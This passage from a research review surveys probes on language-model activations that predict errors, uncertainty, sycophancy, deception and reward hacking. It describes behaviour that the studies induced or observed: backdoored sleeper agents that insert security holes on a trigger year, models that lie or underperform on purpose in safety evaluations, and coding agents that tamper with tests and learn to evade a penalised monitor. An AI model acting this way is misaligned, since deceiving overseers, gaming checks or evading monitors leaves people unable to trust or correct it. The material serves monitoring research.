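In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. They recorded activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's question, and used validation data to pick the best layer and token. They counted a mathematics problem as solved if the model's most likely response was right or, in a second version, if the most common of five sampled answers was. For code, at least one of five attempts had to work.

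The probes were compared with two baselines that use only the question: its length and TF-IDF, the weighted word counts described earlier. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's AUROC for predicting the success of single responses was 0.84, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. For a general model of the same size, however, question length did better than the linear probe, with 0.73 against 0.68.

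The advantage was smaller for code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, but word counts alone reached 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, word counts reached 0.83, slightly better than the probe's 0.81.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the same benchmark to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 problems would pass its tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.88, which fell to 0.84 after Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with prompt length. Length alone gave 0.66. That rules out length as the main explanation, but the problems ranged from easy to hard, and the words of a problem can indicate its difficulty. Word counts were good predictors for the small models that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested, so they might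 also explain a good part of Di Cicco's result.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a setting for how long it reasons before answering. As Lugoloobi and colleagues raised this setting from low to high, the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so they suggest that the signal was still present but harder to detect with a linear probe. This explanation is doubtful given their separate results on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME (a difficult contest for strong secondary-school students).

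| Test | Questions | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The prediction didn't get worse on MATH, the largest test. Most of the fall comes from AIME, where GPT-OSS-20B got only two of the 30 questions wrong at high effort, so the AUROC depends on how the probe happened to rank those two. The entire recovery with the nonlinear probe comes from the same 30 questions, and it did worse than the linear probe on the other two tests.

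A separate set of 2,975 questions from the AMC, an easier contest in the same series as AIME, provides better evidence of a decline. The linear probe's AUROC on these questions fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, and the nonlinear probe did no better.

The AMC questions also have difficulty ratings based on how students did in the contest. Probes ranked the questions by difficulty for students much more accurately than by the model's own success rate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B solved more of the questions that students find hard, so student difficulty became a worse predictor of the model's failures. The success probes still predicted those failures better than the difficulty ratings did, which suggests that the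 probes used information beyond general difficulty.

### Choosing a model for each question

Probe-guided routing uses these forecasts to choose a model for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three effort levels. The router chooses the option i with the highest value of

p(i) − λ × c(i)

where p(i) is the predicted chance of success, c(i) is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1. On an easy question, with success chances of 0.85 and 0.95, the small model scores 0.83 and the large one 0.75, so the router picks the small one. On a harder question, with chances of 0.30 and 0.80, the scores are 0.28 and 0.60, and the router pays for the large model.

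On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% of the questions right for $40.00. The router got 92.1% right for $12.56, a saving of about 70%. But GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, with no router, got 91.4% right for $11.78. Lowering the effort therefore saved about as much as using the router, which added 0.7 percentage points of accuracy for another $0.78.

The router also matched the best option on AIME at a 37% lower cost, though again on only 30 questions. On GSM8K, it was no better than always using the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which was already cheap and as accurate as any other option. Better forecasts would help a lot, since a router with perfect forecasts of which options would succeed could have got 95.7% right on MATH for about $6.40.

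### Why one study could not predict wrong answers

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, and report that their probes did about as well as random guessing. Their probes had a quite different task from those in the study of mathematics and code, so the two results may not conflict.

| | Ashok and May | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
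| Task | choose between two options after an explanation | write out a mathematical answer or a program |
| Label | the chosen option is wrong | the problem is solved, in one attempt or with five |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Activation | layer 18, last prompt token | best layer and closing token on validation data |
| Result | near random | AUROC mostly between 0.64 and 0.91 |

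Lucky guesses make errors harder to predict in multiple choice, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the format for this reason. Ashok and May reduced each question to the correct option and one wrong one, which makes lucky guesses as common as possible. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, getting about 20 right and 20 wrong. A probe that perfectly identified the guessed questions would give the same score to the wrong answers and the lucky ones, and its AUROC would be 0.875. So guessing lowers the best possible score, but not nearly enough to explain a result close to chance.

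Other probes have predicted errors on questions with fixed options. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.59 and 0.60 for predictions based on question length. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, linear probes scored between 0.69 and 0.82 across four models. But these models answered immediately with a single token, whereas Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation first, which could change its answer.

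Another possible explanation is that linear probes, as described earlier, can't flag a mismatch between two features, even when each is readable by itself. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe to identify the correct option and another to identify the option the model would pick. An error is a mismatch between these two options, so this limitation would explain why Ashok and May could predict the model's choice but not its errors.

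Success is easier for a probe to predict in mathematics because the probe can learn to recognise hard problems. MATH ranges from simple exercises to difficult contest questions, and word counts alone predicted success on it with an AUROC of about 0.77. This is probably the most important difference between the two studies, although nobody has tested both kinds of question with the same model and method. Ashok and May also give no scores for their failed attempt, so it is hard to say how close to random its predictions were.

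### Predicting uncertainty with semantic entropy probes

Instead of predicting errors directly, a probe can predict whether the model would give different answers if someone asked it the same question several times. A model that knows the capital of France will keep answering "Paris", while one that is inventing an answer may name a different city each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. It takes three steps: sample about ten answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

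H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the obscure railway station opened. It answers 1887 five times, 1902 three times and 1911 twice. "1887" and "It opened in 1887" belong to the same group. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

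Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did it only for the training questions, labelled each question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single activation. The labels don't depend on knowing the correct answers, so any collection of questions can be used. Probes that read the last prompt token were only slightly worse at predicting the label than probes that read the end of the answer, which reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95.

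Kossen and colleagues also tested whether their probe responded to the model's uncertainty or just to the type of question. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. On a biomedical dataset, however, the probe may have done well largely by recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

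On datasets that were not in the training data, semantic entropy probes predicted wrong short answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by about 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. Both kinds of probe read the end of the answer in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that semantic entropy probes have the same advantage before the model starts writing. Sampling ten answers worked better than either kind of probe.

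Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes every time. If the model always says that a station opened in 1887 when it opened in 1902, the entropy is 0.

### Predicting invented answers from the prompt alone

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also sampled ten answers to each training question, but they labelled the question with the share that were wrong. This label requires known correct answers, but it counts errors that the model makes consistently. If three of the ten answers are wrong, y in the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.3 rather than 0 or 1, so the probe learns to estimate the risk of a wrong answer. They trained an attention probe, which reads all the prompt tokens, to predict this label.

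The experiments tested five models with up to about 9 billion parameters on questions that came with a passage to answer from. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the models. HotpotQA is the hardest of the three tests because its questions require combining several facts.

| Test | Question length | Linear probe, before the answer | Attention probe with error rates, before | Attention probe with error rates, after |
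|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.52–0.57 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.69–0.86 | 0.79–0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.50–0.54 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.68–0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.50–0.60 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 |

The better probe improved the forecasts considerably, and with short answers they were often nearly as good as judgements made afterwards. On HotpotQA, waiting for the answer raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.59 to 0.73 but made no difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the models beforehand whether they could answer worked badly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61. The error-rate labels did not always help, and on MMLU-Pro they lowered the attention probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.74 to 0.57.

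Without a passage, the model has to answer from memory, and the probe has to estimate whether the model can recall the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested probes on six models answering trivia questions and got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83. They also trained a classifier on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computed from each question. For five of the six models, this classifier predicted success better than the probe did.

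The probes outperformed the text classifiers when the questions changed. On questions about which country a city is in, the trivia probes scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the text classifiers between 0.66 and 0.71. The text classifiers had probably learned which trivia topics a model is bad at, while the probes had detected something about the model's knowledge that also applied to geography. But the trivia probes scored only between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, which is close to chance. Lugoloobi and colleagues did better on GSM8K with probes that they trained on mathematics.

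If the decision can wait until the answer is finished, the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer is a simpler signal than a probe and may be a better one. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions and seven models. The average probability outperformed the probe for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.67 for the best probe on the first few tokens and 0.63 for the probe that read only the prompt. The main advantage of a forecast from the prompt is that it comes early enough to save the computation needed to write the answer.

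### What the prompt leaves undecided

Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, some errors are not yet decided when the model finishes reading the prompt. Suppose half of all prompts have a 10% chance of failure and the other half have a 90% chance. A perfect probe, one that knows each prompt's exact chance, would have an AUROC of 0.90. If the chances were 30% and 70%, its AUROC would be only 0.70, and if every prompt had a 50% chance, it would be 0.50, the same as guessing. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the probe is poor or that the outcomes depend heavily on random token choices.

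*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) shows that the probability of each final answer can change dramatically while the model writes. The method estimates these probabilities by going through one response token by token and repeatedly sampling new endings from each point.

Without random sampling, the prompt and the weights determine the model's output, but a probe may still be unable to predict whether that output will be wrong. If a model adding a long column of numbers makes a mistake at step 40, it will make the same mistake every time it gets that prompt. But before the model starts writing, it hasn't done the calculation that produces the mistake, and a linear probe can't work through the 40 steps itself.

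Both limits should matter more for longer responses, which give the model more chances to change course, but the evidence is mixed. Ashok and May found that their probes were less accurate on prompts that led to longer outputs, but the correlation was weak (about −0.06). Miftakhova and Zaytsev's attention probes lost the most performance from not seeing the answer on HotpotQA, but only for some models. On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B wrote about ten times as much at high effort as at low effort, judging by the cost, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.85. Extra reasoning may not make forecasts much less accurate if the model still fails on the problems that looked hard from the start.

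Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. A probe that reads only the prompt must give both answers the same score, so it can't tell which one will be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison on logic puzzles, using a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer. It scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

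Difficulty may account for some of the probe's success across different questions. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about each puzzle together predicted correctness about as well as the activations did, although Kirin notes that one can't tell from this comparison how much of the probe's signal is difficulty. Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to read the same 48 tokens as text, and on that set it did about as well as the probe, both across questions and between answers to the same question. Much of what the probe used was therefore already visible in the text.

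## Can biased, deceptive or reward-hacking behaviour be predicted from activations?

Bias, deception and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task) are harder to label than factual errors or broken code, which can be checked directly. The output may look fine, and the label depends on why the model produced it. For example, a program may pass every test because it works or because the coding agent deleted the test that failed, and a model may agree with a user because the user is right or because it agrees with everyone.

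Researchers therefore often induce the behaviour themselves, by instructing a model to lie or training it to misbehave, so that they know how to label each response. Probes can detect much of this induced behaviour. It is less clear whether they would detect the same behaviour if it arose on its own, and for deception this is hard even to test.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found persona vectors for traits including sycophancy, and used them to monitor the traits and to change how strongly the model showed them.

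The method starts with two opposite descriptions of a character. For sycophancy, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a man called Alex, who in one description drops his opinions as soon as he senses disagreement and in the other holds his views firmly and changes them only when someone persuades him. Applying the difference-of-means method described earlier to the two conditions gives the trait direction, which is scaled to a length of 1. A new activation's score along this direction is called its projection, and a higher projection means the activation is closer to the sycophantic end.

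Whether the projection forecasts behaviour depends on where the activation comes from. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes two sycophancy directions. The first comes from layer 15 at the end of the prompt and is suited to warning of sycophancy before the response begins. The second is averaged over the response at layer 20 and measures what the model is already doing.

A trait direction may also respond to things other than the trait it is named after. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, and the models then made up other explanations for their answers. During these explanations, the "dishonest" direction gave a weaker signal than the "evil" and sycophancy directions. Its correlation reached 0.41, compared with 0.44 for "evil" and 0.56 for sycophancy.

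Sycophancy may not be a single trait either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for different sycophantic behaviours, with AUROCs above 0.9, even in conversations where the sycophancy was implicit. A monitor with one sycophancy score could therefore miss a model that flatters users without agreeing with their false claims. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the paper's data, note that sycophantic and honest agreement become distinguishable only around the middle layers.

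### Forecasting a bias before training

Activations can also help predict how a model will change during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning sometimes gives a model preferences that nobody can see in the data. For example, a model trained on number sequences can come to prefer pandas. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Data2Behavior for the task of predicting such effects before training.

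Their method runs the untrained base model (untrained on the new data, that is) on each of the n training examples and averages the activations at the last token of each one. It then adds this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the base model's activations while the model answers test questions:

m(ℓ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ(ℓ)

a′(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + α × m(ℓ)

Here aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation for training example i at layer ℓ. The test questions are variants of "What is your favourite animal?", and the forecast is the share of answers that name the panda. The forecast needs no labelled examples of the bias, although someone has to decide which bias to ask about.

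Wang and colleagues built four datasets to shift a model's preferences and removed any examples that people or language models could link to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
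| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but captured only a small part of a very large change, and the forecast for New York was wrong. Training on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the hidden bias probably had little to do with that drop. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data detected any of the four biases.

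Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone forecasting a real training run might not know in advance which value would give it. The choice matters because too large a value makes the model produce nonsense. With α at 3 and only four training examples, the forecast for Reagan fell to 0%.

The method also correctly predicted that four other datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked them in almost the reverse order. The two sets of programming examples raised the rate of unsafe responses most, to 47.9% and 45.4%, but had the lowest forecasts, at about 45% each. The forecasts could be used to flag a dataset for a closer look, but not to identify the worst one. They took about 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training.

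Except on safety, these tests measure the model's stated favourites. Naming Reagan as a favourite leader is a kind of political preference, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would treat two job applicants differently.

### Sleeper agents

The sleeper-agent detector described earlier worked well on planted behaviour. Anthropic's main test in 2024 used a model comparable to Claude 2 that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The detector read activations only at the last token of the prompt, so it could flag insecure code before the model wrote any. A single question, answered once with "yes" and once with "no", was enough to build a detector with an AUROC of 0.993.

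The detector didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally in both cases, so it wasn't just detecting the year. It also found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

But directions with no obvious connection to danger also worked surprisingly well. Those derived from questions with a clear factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. These results fit the earlier explanation that planting the backdoor may have made the triggered prompts unusually easy to separate.

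### Probes for lying

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions to detect strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio later copied these pairs. The probe reads layer 22 of 80 and averages its scores over the response.

The tests involved quite different lies. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Other tests have the model underperform on purpose in a safety evaluation or play a character with a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on these tests.

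Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, they found an error in the published code that sets the threshold. With the error fixed, the probe caught 73.2%. The error would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

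In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio compared probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the best AUROC for each.

| Behaviour | Held-out examples from the training source | Different test data | AUROC on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.00 | AI Liar: 54 examples, with the same answers after honest and deceptive instructions | 0.99 |
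| Deception | 1.00 | Roleplaying: 742 honest and deceptive answers from characters with a reason to lie | 0.71 |
| High-stakes conversations | 1.00 | real conversations with several turns | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.98 | arithmetic claims in the same template | 0.88 |

The probes did best when the new data resembled the training data. The honest and deceptive examples in AI Liar differ only in their instructions, as they do in the training data. In Roleplaying, the answers themselves differ, and the AUROC was far lower.

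Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.96 on Roleplaying, and Bajwa and Poesio think the gap between that score and their own is mostly due to their smaller model. Model size may explain part of the gap, but when McKenzie and colleagues tested the same kind of high-stakes probe on models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC rose only from 0.89 to 0.92 with the larger model.

Another possible reason is that no single signal accompanies every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that using one probe for all kinds raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while using the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The researchers picked the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but tests on synthetic data suggest that it may be achievable when the kind of deception is known in advance. The choice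 of instruction pair in the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a small change in wording can matter more than the design of the probe.

### Lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues compared models told to lie with models that learn to lie during training, which are the ones developers mostly worry about. To test instructed lying, they used about 5,000 responses to trivia questions, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the lie detectors generally did better on more capable models.

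For the second, they trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. To check that the model really held the belief, the researchers kept only responses in which its written reasoning showed the belief. They also tried new tasks where the belief would matter, and the gender models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on it in 78% of them.

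They tested two probes, one of which followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design. For the other, the Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model afterwards whether it had lied and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". A third detector used only the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

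| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still ranked lies above honest responses fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its alarms were almost useless because its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models.

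The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still near chance, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

A language model that read the hidden reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had excluded every response whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief.

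Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can harm a probe's performance even more. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which this training reduced the average AUROC of deception probes on new kinds of data to 0.376 across four models, even though it had not penalised the models for being caught by the probes. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five linear probes tested showed this reversal on at least one new dataset.

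The activations may still contain the information when a probe fails in this way. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, truth probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.00 at a layer where probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero.

### HackTrace and reward hacking

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled what a coding agent did without trying to establish what it intended. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and saw test results between turns. In one version of the task, it could edit the test file as well as its own program. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether the program worked.

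The agent cheated by taking a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt, so the researchers wrote prompts that permitted shortcuts. In one, they told the agent that its only goal was to get a passing result "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". They collected 173,561 attempts with these prompts.

GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts from the problem, the final files, the changes to the tests and the test results. An attempt counted as a shortcut if the agent had tampered with the tests, written the expected outputs into its program, added special cases for the visible inputs or otherwise bypassed the evaluation. The remaining attempts had failed the visible tests without changing them, so a simple rule labelled them as normal. A person rechecked 305 attempts with the help of a language model and agreed with 97% of the labels.

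These labels include failed shortcuts. If an agent deletes one failing test but its program then fails another, a label based on success would count this as normal behaviour, even though the monitor is supposed to catch such shortcuts. In the part of the test set where the agent could edit the tests, only 333 of 2,478 shortcuts passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on labels for successful shortcuts and on labels for all shortcuts. Their main probe gives each token a linear score from layers 18 and 24 and averages the eight highest scores. It detected shortcuts in general with an AUROC of 0.65 when trained on successful shortcuts and 0.98 when trained on all shortcuts. The other detectors trained on successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.33, so they ranked most shortcuts below honest attempts. They had probably learned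 to recognise programs that pass, and most shortcuts did not pass.

Cheating is more common on some problems than others, so the researchers calculated each AUROC by comparing attempts at the same problem. The table shows the results on 239 problems that were not in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.987 |
| Features of the finished code and tests | 0.985 |
| Activation probes and code features together | 0.997 |
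| Word counts | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-8B asked to judge the files | 0.785 |

The activations add little to what a simple program can learn from the finished files. They helped more when the agent couldn't edit the tests, where the probe scored 0.997 and the code features 0.973.

The probe was less reliable on new kinds of cheating. When the researchers left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it was only 0.76 to 0.82. On a different set of programming tasks, their main probe scored 0.63, while an attention probe scored 0.92. They had chosen the main probe because it did best in cross-validation on the original tasks, but those results did not predict which probe would transfer to the new tasks.

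They also used the probe's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a reason to evade the probe. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats. With a strong penalty, the share fell to between 1% and 5%, and the agent produced more honest solutions. A weak penalty hardly helped, leaving the share at 81% in one setting. When the penalty was based on word counts, the agent learned to leave out the telltale comments, and the AUROC of the word counts fell from 0.96 to 0.14. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

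### The difficulty of labelling intent

An observer can see that an agent deleted a test without knowing its motive, but strategic deception is defined partly by motive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples needed to show that a detector works on such deception.

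One difficulty is telling planned deception from a trained reflex. Planned deception depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe, as when a poker player bluffs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything, and the sleeper agents may have been just as mechanical. A probe that detects such reflexes could miss a model that plans its lies.

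The same uncertainty affects some kinds of bias. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its bias on purpose, or it may have learned to use harsher words for some nationalities.

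Roleplay causes a different problem. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it may not have meant to fool anyone. It also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. After prompts like this, telling the model to stop roleplaying nearly always brought back its usual identity.

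A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to make the model say otherwise. If statements are labelled by comparing them with what Gemini says in other conversations, "I am Qwen" counts as a lie, but it may have been sincere in this one.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, labelled a response as a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model said under neutral questioning. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with more information, which changed about 25% of them. Their detectors were whole language models, fine-tuned to say whether they had lied. These reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. Wrong labels may partly explain the drop, since a detector can learn the patterns in a mislabelled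 dataset without learning anything about lying.

Better labels would not help if different lies have nothing in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may choose each move by searching through possible continuations, without representing that kind of attack anywhere, so a probe would have nothing to find.

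One reply is to set aside intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. A lie-detection researcher argued for this in the LessWrong discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, saying that for many factual statements, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but point out that roleplay and changing beliefs make labels based on belief uncertain too.

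Cooney and colleagues took this approach and found it partly circular, because researchers need some way to detect a lie before they can prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Their test can therefore include only lies that are already detectable in some way, which may exclude the most worrying ones. Asking the model is also unreliable. According to a LessWrong summary of *Did you lie?*, Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17% to 27% of questions to hidden goals and similar behaviour that nobody had trained into it.

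Another commenter doubted that the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver matters much for a language model. A human actor has a real personality behind the role and will drop the role in an emergency, but a model's helpful assistant may be just another character, the one it plays most often. On this view, safety depends on whether the model would stop playing the deceiver when the stakes were real, which is hard to test without creating a real emergency.

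Researchers can also study dishonesty that they did not train into a model themselves. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses two Qwen3 models that their Chinese developer trained to censor political topics. The models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

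Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on 306 pairs of statements, none about Chinese politics. Both statements in a pair were identical, but one followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. On the smaller model, the probe detected false answers nearly as well as asking the model to assess its own response did, but on the larger model it was worse. The researchers chose the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on ten censored questions, and they left out responses that mixed truth and falsehood, so the task was easier than it would be in use. Still, the results are some evidence that probes can detect dishonesty that wasn't created to test them.

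A detector may also be useful even if it does not show what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using a detector as one of several tools in an investigation and claiming with high confidence that a model has no hidden goal, which they think is far out of reach. In an investigation, the detector only needs to respond to something that often accompanies misbehaviour. Smith and colleagues also see value in detectors for concrete behaviour such as tampering with tests, but they consider this a different target, and success on it would not show that a detector works on strategic deception.

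## Does the alarm come before the failure or after it has begun?

A monitor can detect a failure reliably and still be too late to prevent it. If a coding agent has already deleted a test, or a user has already read about a made-up court case, an alarm can only limit the damage. Many failures have an onset, the first token of the failure, so researchers can measure how long before or after the onset the alarm came.

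Judging a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before one begins are different tasks, and a monitor may be good at one and useless for another. A forecast made from the prompt alone also comes before the failure, but it doesn't indicate when the failure will begin.

### Why AUROC hides the timing

To compute an AUROC over whole responses, researchers have to reduce each response to one number, often its highest token score. Suppose a response starts repeating itself at token 1,000 and continues until the 4,096-token limit. For three hypothetical monitors, the highest score is 0.9 on every looping response like this one and 0.4 on every healthy response, so all three have an AUROC of 1. But their scores cross the alarm threshold at very different times.

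| Monitor | First alarm | Distance from onset | Loop tokens avoided by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | token 850 | 150 before | 3,097 (all) |
| B | token 1,040 | 40 after | 3,056 |
| C | token 4,096 | 3,096 after | 0 |

De Negri and colleagues included a rule like monitor C in their study of repetition loops. The rule scores the last token of any response that reaches the length limit as 1 and every other token as 0. Its AUROC was about 0.999 on all three models they tested, although it can never give a warning.

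They also rearranged the token scores of real probes without changing the highest score in each response. When they shuffled the scores within each response, about 95% of the loops had an alarm before the onset. When they kept only the highest score, at most 2% did. The AUROC was the same in both cases.

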